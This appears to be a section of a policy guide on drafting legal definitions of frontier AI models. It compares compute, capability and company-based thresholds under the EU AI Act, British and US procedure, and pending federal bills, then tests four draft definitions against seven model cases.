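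Drafters also need to show which conditions belong together. Suppose a law covers "a model that is general-purpose and trained with more than 10^25 operations or able to help make a biological weapon". The law would cover the university's virus-design model if "general-purpose" applies only to the compute condition, but not if it applies to both conditions. Putting the conditions in lettered paragraphs would make clear which reading is meant.

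### The EU's presumption

The EU's AI Act combines compute and capability through a rebuttable presumption, which treats a model as covered unless its developer proves otherwise. The Act's top tier is general-purpose models "with systemic risk". A model is in this tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3(64) defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.

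That definition ranks models, and a developer could not apply it with confidence before training. Article 51 therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A developer planning the 2.4 × 10^25 model would have to notify the European Commission under Article 52 within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, developers should estimate the total number of operations before the main training run, so the notice may be due before the model exists.

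The guidelines also give a lower compute figure, 10^23 operations. As a rough indication, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than that and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The provider of such a model has the Act's basic duties, and has the stricter ones only if the model reaches the top tier.

With its notice, the developer can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks. Maldonado describes this as showing that the model's capabilities are inferior to those of the most advanced models. The developer has to make the case, which is sensible because it has the evidence. If the Commission finds the argument insufficient, the model stays in the top tier.

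This argument gets easier to make as the best models improve. A model trained with 2.4 × 10^25 operations might have been among the leaders in 2024 and well behind them in 2026. The tier would hold only the current leaders if the Commission accepted the argument whenever a model had fallen behind, but it would grow every year if the Commission took "exceptionally" to mean rarely. How the Commission handles rebuttals therefore largely determines whether the EU has a relative test or a fixed one.

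The Commission can also designate a model that falls below 10^25. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII sets out seven criteria:

- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or related measures such as cost and energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
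- its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high if at least 10,000 registered business users there have access to it; and
- the number of registered end users.

Designation lets the EU cover powerful models that fall below its compute threshold because they were trained efficiently, and California has no equivalent. The Commission could designate a leading model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, while SB 53 would place no duties on it. However, the Commission could not designate the university's virus-design model, because the procedure applies only to general-purpose models, even though Annex XIII mentions biological sequences as a type of input or output.

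A developer with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation once six months have passed. If the Commission refuses, the developer can ask again six months later.

Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the compute figure or add benchmarks to reflect developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission does this through a delegated act, which is a rule it makes under powers in the statute. The act takes effect only if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents the member governments, objects within three months. They can extend that period by another three months.

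The Commission has been slow to use this power. Maldonado still gave the figure as 10^25 in 2026, two years after the Act became law. The Commission's "digital omnibus" of November 2025 proposed amendments to other parts of the Act but did not change the figure. An outdated number does less harm in the EU than it would in California, because rebuttal can remove models from the category and designation can add them. But each correction requires a judgement about a particular model, so the system needs expert staff, and companies can challenge the decisions in court.

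### Who may change the line

The Commission is one of several kinds of body that could hold the power to revise a definition.

| Who decides | Example | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | California, under SB 53 | Strongest democratic authority | May take years, or never act |
| Ministers, supervised by Parliament | British secondary legislation | Can act within weeks or months | Can alter what Parliament enacted |
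| Regulator | The FRONTIER Act's new Under Secretary | Expertise and continuity | Slow procedures and lawsuits |
| Technical body | Maldonado's proposal for the United States | Closest to the evidence | Unelected officials decide who has duties |

SB 53 leaves changes to the definition to the legislature, which may ignore the Department of Technology's annual recommendations. A 2025 US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, also left them to legislators. It set a threshold of 10^26 operations and let the Energy Secretary propose a new definition, which would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

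A definition that needed an act of Congress for every revision would often be out of date. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in only seven weeks. Four months after its introduction, however, one of its sponsors was still rewriting it.

Maldonado would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute, consult the private sector and develop a "dynamic definition" based on dangerous capabilities, along with a process for updating it. That would keep the definition in line with the evidence, but it would also let the companies that know most about frontier models influence whether the law covers them. The centre would therefore need to publish its advice and the companies' submissions.

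### Secondary legislation in Britain

A British bill would probably let ministers change the figures by regulations. Under the negative procedure, a minister makes the regulations and they stay in force unless either House of Parliament votes to annul them, normally within 40 days. Under the affirmative procedure, both Houses must approve them. MPs and peers can accept or reject regulations but can almost never amend them.

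Rejection is rare under either procedure. The Commons annulled an order on paraffin prices in 1979 and has hardly ever rejected regulations since. But under the affirmative procedure, ministers must defend each change in a debate. The debate is worth having when a change would put new duties on companies or release a leading developer from existing ones. The negative procedure would be enough for small changes to what a notice must contain.

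The main objection concerns powers that let ministers amend an Act of Parliament itself. Lawyers call these "Henry VIII powers", after a 1539 statute that gave the king's proclamations the force of law. A power to change the compute figure in Schedule 1 of the sample clause would be one, because a schedule is part of an Act. Critics say ministers can use such powers to rewrite what Parliament debated, with much less scrutiny. For example, a minister might raise the threshold just before a favoured company finished training a model.

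Putting an initial figure in the Act, with a narrow power to change it, is better than leaving the number to regulations because it gives MPs something definite to debate. Leaving it to regulations would avoid the label, but Parliament would be voting on a law without knowing whether it covered five companies or 500.

British courts interpret Henry VIII powers strictly. In *R (Public Law Project) v Lord Chancellor* (2016), the government had a power to amend a schedule listing the kinds of case eligible for civil legal aid, and it tried to use that power to exclude people who failed a residence test. The Supreme Court held that it could not, because the power concerned types of legal service, and the residence test excluded people for a reason unrelated to the service they needed. By the same reasoning, a power to change "the amount of training compute" would probably not let a minister switch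 to a test of company spending. If Parliament wants ministers to be able to replace the measure, it should give them that power explicitly.

Merger control provides a useful precedent. The Enterprise Act 2002 let ministers change the turnover figure that brings a takeover within the competition rules, and required the competition regulator to review the figure and advise them. In 2020 ministers reduced it from £70 million to £1 million for takeovers in some industries, including AI. For most industries, though, the figure stayed at £70 million for about two decades, which shows that a power to update a threshold does not ensure that anyone will use it.

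### American agencies after Chevron

Under a doctrine called Chevron deference, US federal courts used to have to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous term in a statute. The Supreme Court ended that doctrine in 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what the term means, and follow the agency's interpretation only if its reasoning persuades them.

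*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. A federal energy efficiency statute covers "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy issued a rule that counted motors of up to three horsepower as small. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above one horsepower were not small. The court upheld the rule because it found the statute ambiguous and the department's interpretation reasonable. Today a court would compare the two definitions and choose the one it thought closer to the statute.

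The same could happen to an AI law. Suppose Congress regulated "the most powerful AI models", and an agency interpreted this to mean every model above 10^25 operations. A developer could argue that its model, at 3 × 10^25, was nowhere near the most powerful, and the judge would not have to defer to the agency.

Congress can prevent most of this by expressly telling an agency to define the term. As in the British legal aid case, the wording of that authority matters. An agency that can change only the compute figure may be unable to respond if a breakthrough makes compute a poor measure. But if the statute lets the agency define the term however it likes, opponents can invoke two constitutional doctrines. The major questions doctrine requires clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. The nondelegation doctrine requires Congress to supply an "intelligible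 principle" to guide the agency. The Supreme Court has struck down statutes under the nondelegation doctrine only twice, both times in 1935, but it may become stricter. A sensible middle course is for the statute to let the agency choose the measure but specify which risks the definition must address.

Procedure causes further delay. An agency must usually publish a proposal, invite comments, respond to them, and then wait 30 to 60 days before the final rule takes effect. This can take several months to several years, and White House review of important rules typically adds several months. If the largest training runs keep growing about fivefold a year, they will be 25 times larger by the end of a two-year rulemaking. Agencies can skip steps for "good cause", and the Commerce Department waived the 30-day wait in October 2023 for a rule on sales of AI chips to China. Congress could also write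 a shorter procedure into an AI statute.

*Loper Bright* concerns federal agencies, so it does not affect how California revises SB 53. The legislature there makes any change itself.

### The federal bills of late 2026

The FRONTIER Act's July text has the most detailed updating clause of the current proposals. It also corrected a fault in its predecessor, the June draft of the Great American AI Act, which applied only to frontier developers with more than $50 million in revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum noted. *The best AI bill Congress hasn’t introduced yet* pointed out that this would exempt Safe Superintelligence, a start-up with more than $3 billion in funding but no revenue, which could train a model above 10^26 operations without telling anyone. Under the July text, any developer that trains such a model has the basic duties, and revenue matters only for the two higher tiers.

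The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives lets a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, raise but not lower the compute, revenue and spending thresholds. The bill also requires the official to set each threshold at the level that best covers developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms.

Those instructions conflict, because better algorithms are a reason to lower a compute threshold and the official can only raise it. The official could find that models trained with 6 × 10^25 operations posed a catastrophic risk and still have no power to cover them. This limit assures small developers that officials cannot extend the law to them. But Anthropic has disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations, so that assurance no longer seems to justify the gap in coverage.

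The bill requires a review at least every two years, and the official must publish the result with reasons. A change cannot take effect until 180 days after publication. Companies do not need six months to prepare, because every change under this bill would remove duties rather than add them.

The clause also refers to "subsection (l) of section 2", which does not exist because section 2 is divided into numbered paragraphs. A court would probably read this as the twelfth paragraph. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that only a single line in the definitions creates the new post. If the post were vacant, nobody could revise the thresholds.

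Trahan published a summary of a revised bill on 19 November but had not released the full text ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The July text would stop states from imposing new duties in the areas it covers, but the revision would let stricter state laws survive. California could then presumably lower its threshold to 10^25 operations, even if the federal official could not. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the revision would also add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help to build new models. Those rules concern an ability that a model trained with far less than 10^26 operations might have.

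Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. His news release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes the bill's target as "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development". The most advanced models and the most dangerous ones are different groups, as the virus designer shows, so the bill's operative definition has to cover one group or both. The choice matters because the bill would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Developers must be able to tell in advance whether they need that approval.

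The SAFE AI Act is at an earlier stage. Its sponsors published an outline on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Transformer reports that the Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. An entity-based test would suit the first measure because the evaluators would work with a whole company rather than one model. The second measure needs a capability scale that can measure growth, such as an index of many benchmarks.

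Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. If the largest training runs grew fivefold a year, they would be about 11 times larger by then, so a compute figure chosen when the bill passed could be outdated before any company had to comply. A regulator could avoid that by setting the figure shortly before the duties begin. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers have not agreed on which core ideas should go into final legislation, so none of these definitions is settled.

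### The supercomputer precedent

The United States has already tried to regulate the most powerful computers with a single number. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a supercomputer by its speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). By 1999, sellers had to notify the government before exporting a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to countries including China, India and Russia. Ordinary computers soon approached that speed, and Presidents Clinton and Bush raised the limit five times in two and a half years.

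| Announced | New limit (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| July 1999 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The last limit was 95 times the original one. The government kept raising the limit because the old ones hurt American computer makers, who could not easily sell products that foreign buyers could get elsewhere. Congress made the problem worse by requiring a wait of about six months before an increase took effect. The limit announced in July 1999 did not take effect until January 2000, and the White House announced the next one within weeks.

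The system failed despite frequent revision, because the unit of measurement had also stopped working. The rules measured each computer separately, but buyers could link many cheap machines to do the work of one large one. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* says the controls were "ineffective at best" for several years as a result. The government replaced MTOPS with a different measure in 2006.

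Training compute could fail in the same two ways. The threshold can become too low, since at fivefold annual growth the largest training runs become about 56 times larger in two and a half years. Compute can also stop being a good measure of ability, as developers gain more from distillation, reasoning training and other methods that add little to total training compute. The final text of SB 1047 let a state agency revise the compute figure but not replace compute with another measure, and the FRONTIER Act's July text has the same limit. An agency with only that power could have kept raising the MTOPS figure without solving the problem of linked machines.

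### Certainty and flexibility

A developer planning a billion-dollar training run needs to know months in advance which rules will apply, but a regulator that learns of a much cheaper way to train dangerous models may need to act within weeks. No procedure fully meets both needs, but a drafter can reduce the conflict by using different procedures for different kinds of change.

Notice periods should depend on whether a change adds or removes duties. A company gaining duties needs time to hire staff and arrange tests, so three to six months is reasonable, while a company losing duties needs no notice. For emergencies, British law has the "made affirmative" procedure, under which regulations take effect at once but lapse unless both Houses approve them within a fixed period, often 28 or 40 days.

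A default value prevents gaps when an update is late. The final text of SB 1047 required a state agency to set new compute thresholds by 2027 and kept the old ones in force until it did, but this meant that nothing would change if the agency never acted. Parliament could instead write a schedule of future values into the Act. Income tax allowances are similar, since they rise with prices unless Parliament decides otherwise. If the law aimed at a fixed level of ability, the compute figure might halve each January, from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 and then 2.5 × 10^24, unless ministers chose another value. Developers could look up the figure years ahead. The rate would be a guess, and ministers would have to correct it if the regulator received more notices than it could read.

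Regular reviews are useful only if somebody has to respond to them. California's annual recommendations can go unanswered, so a British law should require ministers to publish a reply, with reasons, by a fixed date.

Drafters forget exit rules more often than any other device. The FRONTIER Act's basic tier covers any developer that "has trained" a frontier model, so a company that trained one in 2025 and then left the field would still be a frontier developer ten years later. Its higher tiers do better because they count only the past 36 months. The best ground for ending a model's coverage is a finding by the regulator that the model adds little to what people can already do with other tools. Even then, the law could still require developers to report incidents, which is inexpensive.

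These devices could fit into Schedule 1 as follows:

> (1) A general-purpose AI model is a notifiable model if:
>
> (a) its training compute exceeds 10^25 operations, or its developer has reasonable grounds to expect that it will; or
>
> (b) its developer meets the developer condition.
>
> (2) A notifiable model is a frontier model if it meets the capability condition.
>
> (3) The regulator may designate any other AI model that meets the capability condition as a frontier model.
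>
> (4) The Secretary of State may by regulations raise or lower the figure in subsection (1)(a), or replace training compute with another measure of how a developer made a model.
>
> (5) Regulations under subsection (4) require the approval of both Houses. If they extend duties to more models, they take effect three months after that approval, except in an emergency.
>
> (6) The AI Security Institute must publish advice each year on whether subsection (1) is still suitable, and the Secretary of State must publish a reply within 60 days.
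>
> (7) The regulator must release a frontier model from this Act, apart from the duty to report incidents, if it finds that the model no longer adds materially to the risks in section 1. A developer may apply for release every six months.

Subsection (1) uses "or" because meeting it triggers only a notice and a first round of tests. Subsection (2) narrows the group before the heavier duties begin. Subsection (3) works like the EU's power of designation but also covers specialist models, so the main definition of "frontier model" would have to include designated models as well as general-purpose ones. Subsection (4) is a Henry VIII power, and peers would question it. Ministers could answer that it changes only the first filter. Adding a new dangerous ability to the capability condition would still take an Act of Parliament.

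## Trying a draft definition on real cases

Before a clause reaches Parliament, a drafter can test it on models whose proper treatment is already clear. This exposes faults that are easy to miss when reading the text, including one in the sample compute schedule.

### The procedure

1. Choose one duty, because a definition that suits a short notice may be wrong for a ban.
2. List the models that the duty must reach and the models it must not, with a reason for each.
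3. Write down the facts the clause depends on, with their dates, and mark any that only the developer knows.
4. Apply the clause to each model as a developer's lawyer would. Record the result as correct, missed, wrongly covered or impossible to tell.
5. Change one element of the clause and run the whole list again.

The drafter has to write the lists before seeing the results, or they will be tempted to decide that a model the definition missed was never dangerous. They also have to test every case again after each change to the definition, because a fix for one case often gets another wrong.

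A definition can wrongly include a model or wrongly leave one out, and these errors are not always equally serious. Brundage and colleagues warn that small start-ups might give up on launching a product if they could not afford even a basic audit. But in a law meant to prevent large-scale loss of life, it is usually worse to miss a dangerous model, which could then go unexamined.

For this trial, the duty is to let the AI Security Institute test a model for dangerous abilities before anyone uses it for other work, inside or outside the company. The seven cases are:

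- **Claude Fable 5.2**, Anthropic's leading closed model, which customers can use but not download. The law must cover it.
- **Kimi K3.1 Pro**, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, which lets anyone download the weights. The law must cover it.
- **OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model.** On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts that this model had produced, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. The law must cover it, because the duty applies to internal use.
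- **A distilled model.** This is the invented student with 50 billion active parameters, trained by a leading developer. Suppose that it can still break into a corporate network but would score only 157 on the Epoch index. The law must cover it.
- **A retailer's fine-tuned version of K3.1 Pro**, which answers customers' questions. The law must not cover it, because the retailer has added nothing dangerous and Moonshot already has a duty to submit the original. The retailer's revenue is $2 billion a year.
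- **The university's virus-design model.** The law must cover it.
- **A team of 100 agents** built on Kimi K2.5, an older Moonshot model. Suppose that the team can break into a network that defeats a single copy. The law must cover it.

All seven satisfy the base definition taken from the treaty, so the results depend only on the cut-off test. The four drafts are:

> **Draft A (compute).** A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations.
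>
> **Draft B (relative capability).** A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that scores no more than 14 points below the best model on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
>
> **Draft C (company and compute).** A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations by a developer whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.
>
> **Draft D (presumption and designation).** A general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as a frontier model unless its developer proves that the model has none of the listed abilities. The regulator may designate any other AI model that has one of these abilities, alone or in a team.

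The "listed abilities" are those in the sample capability condition. Drafts A, C and D use the same compute figure, so differences between their results come from their structure. All three count operations under the first four subsections of the sample compute schedule and, for now, leave out the fifth, which defines when a person who modifies a model becomes its developer.

### What outsiders know about the named models

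Anthropic has given no compute figure for Fable 5.2, and the evidence conflicts. Most of the company's 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations, but Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the earlier Fable 5 as the public version of Mythos, which may have taken about 1.3 × 10^27. Fable 5.2 is far above 10^26 if it came from the same training run, but below it if it is like most of the company's 2026 models. It is probably above 10^25 either way, since Epoch AI put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much weaker model from early 2025, at 3.4 × 10^25.

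Replacing Fable 5.2 with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra would not help. Epoch AI predicted that "GPT-6" would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5, which it had estimated at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP. That suggests a figure above 10^25 but does not indicate whether it exceeds 10^26.

Capability scores are easier to find, but they change over time and with the benchmarks used. Fable 5.2's score of 174 dates from November. In September, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave GPT-6 Astra 166, Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. By November, Epoch AI's figure for GPT-6 Astra had risen to 169. On software engineering benchmarks alone, the top two models from September swap places, with Fable 5.1 at 167 and GPT-6 Astra at 164. A 14-point margin is wide enough to allow for differences like these. With a three-point margin, the law would have excluded GPT-5.6 Sol in September by one point.

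Public accounts of K3.1 Pro do not give the number of training tokens, so the regulator would have to calculate how many tokens it would take to reach each threshold. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model has 104 billion active parameters. Under the usual formula, each token takes 6 × (1.04 × 10^11), or about 6.2 × 10^11, operations. Training would therefore pass 10^25 operations after about 16 trillion tokens and 10^26 after about 160 trillion.

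Moonshot trained an earlier model on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report by its Kimi Team. With the same amount of data, K3.1 Pro's pre-training would have taken 9.7 × 10^24 operations, 3% short of 10^25. But The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the company says it used much more computing in post-training for K3.1 Pro than for the original K3. The total for K3.1 Pro is probably above 10^25 and very unlikely to be near 10^26.

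There seems to be no Epoch score for K3.1 Pro either. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked the original K3 third on its own index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Other estimates measure how far open-weight models in general trail closed ones:

- Epoch AI reports an average gap of about 7 points on its index.
- Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities in October 2026.
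- *How far behind are open models?* found an earlier lag of four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

At 14 points a year, even ten months amounts to only about 12 points. K3.1 Pro would then score between 162 and 167, above draft B's current threshold of 160. If the draft allowed a gap of only 7 points, whether K3.1 Pro met the threshold would depend on which benchmarks the index used.

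OpenAI's unreleased model has no public compute figure or index score.

Kimi K2.5 is the easiest of the named models to place. *Kimi K2.5* explains that the model is built on Kimi K2, which has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. That implies about 3 × 10^24 training operations. Even if Moonshot later doubled the training, the total would be only about 6 × 10^24.

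A regulator applying the four drafts would therefore have to ask developers for:

- active parameters and tokens for each stage of training, including any earlier model;
- the operations spent on reinforcement learning, teacher models and synthetic data;
- the date on which staff first used the model for ordinary work;
- test results for the listed abilities, with safeguards removed; and
- the group's revenue, which a private company such as Moonshot need not publish.

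### The results

The table shows whether each draft covers each case. "Probably" means that the result depends on an estimate.

| Case | Should the law cover it? | A: compute | B: relative capability | C: company and compute | D: presumption and designation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Yes | Probably | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Probably | Probably | Cannot tell | Probably |
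| OpenAI's unreleased model | Yes | Probably | Cannot tell | Probably | Probably |
| Distilled model | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Retailer's fine-tuned version | No | **Probably** | **Probably** | **Probably** | **Probably** |
| Virus-design model | Yes | **No** | **No** | **No** | After designation |
| Team of 100 agents | Yes | **No** | **No** | **No** | After designation |

Bold type marks the errors. Draft D has only one, but it relies on a regulator to find out about models and test them, whereas applying the other drafts mostly takes arithmetic.

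### Why the drafts disagree

**The unreleased model** causes two problems for draft B. Epoch AI cannot score a model that its testers cannot use, so OpenAI could stay outside the law by not releasing it. The model might also change which other models qualify. If it would score 185, and "the best model" includes unreleased ones, the threshold rises to 171 and K3.1 Pro probably no longer qualifies, but Moonshot would have no way of knowing. A relative test should therefore measure the gap from the best *released* model and require developers to run the same benchmarks on their internal models.

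**Kimi K3.1 Pro** has an uncertain status under draft C because of Moonshot's revenue. Its compute could also be disputed, and the case reveals a flaw in the sample compute schedule. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* describes how Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three subject areas and three levels of reasoning effort, and then distilled them into one. Subsection (4) of the schedule excludes the original training of a separate teacher. Suppose pre-training took 9.7 × 10^24 operations and reinforcement learning took 2 × 10^23 for each teacher. The total would be 1.15 × 10^25, but the schedule would leave out all nine teachers' reinforcement learning and put the model just below the threshold.

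Any developer could exploit this gap by doing its reinforcement learning on teachers and copying the results into the model it releases. The drafter could close the gap by adding "unless the same developer trained that model chiefly in order to produce this one" to subsection (4). Moonshot's teachers would then count, but the teacher of the invented student model still would not, because its developer built it as a flagship product.

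**The distilled model** is above the threshold in drafts A and C only because the sample schedule counts the computing used to run its teacher. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) instead recommend that regulators account for the compute saved by distillation and similar techniques, which they estimate can be up to tenfold. Multiplying the student's own 6 × 10^24 operations by ten would give 6 × 10^25. Because this calculation treats the largest estimated saving as typical, it is more suitable as evidence for designating a model than as a rule that applies automatically.

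Draft B misses the student for a different reason. Its index measures general ability, and the student has lost much of its other ability while keeping a dangerous skill.

All four drafts wrongly cover **the retailer's version** because it inherits the compute and most of the ability of K3.1 Pro. Under Draft D, the retailer could argue that its version has none of the listed abilities, but that would be hard to prove. Metro Libre reports that K3.1 Pro solves 81% of the problems in a hacking benchmark, even though Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from its training.

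Restoring subsection (5) corrects the error. Fine-tuning on ten billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^21 operations, or less than 0.1% of the original training compute. That is far below both the one-third limit and the 15% at which Pistillo and Villalobos would start counting fine-tuning. They chose 15% because fine-tuning raised a model's performance by a statistically significant amount, about 2%, once it reached 14.4% of the original compute.

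But subsection (5) needs an exception for anyone who materially improves a listed ability. Suppose a second company uses the same 6 × 10^21 operations to train K3.1 Pro on the kind of material Moonshot removed. Moonshot says a version without the restrictions solved 90.5% of the hacking problems. If fine-tuning with so little compute could recover most of that difference, no threshold based on a percentage of compute would distinguish this company from the retailer.

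**The virus-design model** falls outside drafts A, B and C because it is not general-purpose. Drafts A and C would still not cover it if those words were deleted, because its training compute is almost certainly too low. Draft D can cover the model, but possibly too late, because the duty is to have it tested before anyone uses it, and the regulator may not hear of it until the university publishes its results. Brundage and colleagues suggest using several thresholds, some based on particular kinds of risk, and covering any model that meets at least one. A requirement to notify the regulator of biological models trained with more than 10^23 operations, the figure in the Biden order, would give it a chance to act in time.

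**The team of agents** is the hardest case. LLM Stats reports that K2.5 can coordinate up to 100 sub-agents and finish long tasks in about 80% less time. This gain in speed does not prove that a team can do things a single copy cannot. But more computing during use can partly replace training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to run a model can usually cut the computing needed to train it by a factor of about 100. If that held for 100 agents, a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 3 × 10^26. It probably holds only in part, because agents duplicate one another's work, but a low training figure is still weak evidence that a team is harmless.

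It is also unclear who should have the duty. Designating K2.5 would place it on Moonshot, although someone else may have written the software that makes copies of the model work as a team. Brundage and colleagues say a developer can be a company that significantly extends a model's capabilities by adding features such as tools. Draft D should likewise let the regulator designate an AI *system* as well as a model, and put the duty for a system on whoever built that system.

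The last test changes only the compute threshold, raising it from 10^25 to 10^26. Drafts A and C then correctly exclude the retailer's version, but they also wrongly exclude K3.1 Pro and the distilled model, and Fable 5.2 can no longer be classified without Anthropic's records. A badly chosen threshold does less damage in draft D, because the regulator could still designate the models it wrongly excludes.

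### Signs that a definition is failing

Once the law is in force, the regulator's own records will show whether the definition still works. Four signs are worth watching for.

**The number of covered models rises.** *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that about 30 publicly available models were above 10^25 operations in April 2025, and two were above 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 and 81, with more models added each year than the year before. Dangerous models may be multiplying too, so the regulator should compare the count with the test results. If tests of 150 models produce three findings of a listed ability, the filter is too wide and ministers should raise or replace it. If they produce 60, the filter is working and the institute needs more staff. In the meantime, officials with technical knowledge could grant quick exemptions,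 which Brundage and colleagues call "triaging".

**Developers cluster just under the line.** Pistillo and Villalobos quote the legal scholar Sandra Wachter, who warned that a compute threshold encourages companies to optimise models to fall below it without necessarily making them less dangerous. To detect this, a regulator can count the models just below and just above the threshold, in bands of equal proportional width. Eleven models between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25, and only two between 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^25, would be suspicious. Outside estimates are too rough for this comparison. When Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25, it thought another 22 were below but could not rule them out. The regulator would therefore need developers to report their compute totals once they reach a lower figure, such as 5 × 10^24.

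Models can cluster below the line for reasons other than avoidance. Epoch AI argues, for example, that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 largely because of market pressure. If developers are avoiding the line, lowering it slightly will only move the cluster. It would be better to test a sample of the models below the line and designate any that have a listed ability, which removes the reward for staying below it.

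**Disputes are about how to count compute.** If developers keep asking about the same issue, such as teacher models, the regulator should publish a rule with a worked example. If every dispute raises a new technique, compute may no longer be a useful measure. One such technique is model expansion, in which a developer enlarges a trained model instead of starting again. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that it saves 20–76% of the compute. A model that would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations from scratch might therefore take between 2.9 × 10^24 and 9.6 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. They recommend factoring the saving into the calculation, but the developer and the regulator would then have to agree on how much compute a training run that never happened would have used. Ministers would do better to use their power to replace compute with another measure.

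**An incident involves a model outside the law's scope.** The concern need not wait for actual harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 could turn published security fixes into working attacks before users received the update. When something like this happens, the regulator should find out which part of the definition let the model through:

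- If the model was below the compute figure, the regulator should designate it and test others trained in a similar way.
- If the danger came from tools or a team of agents, the tests need to include them.
- If the developer was too small for a financial test, that test should no longer exempt anyone from the first notice.

The obvious response, lowering the compute threshold to the level of the model in the incident, is often a poor one because it may cover hundreds of harmless models and still miss the next unusual one. Sometimes the definition needs no change. If criminals used an ordinary model for fraud, and dozens of other models could have helped them equally well, the model was rightly outside a frontier law, and the remedy lies in the rules on fraud.
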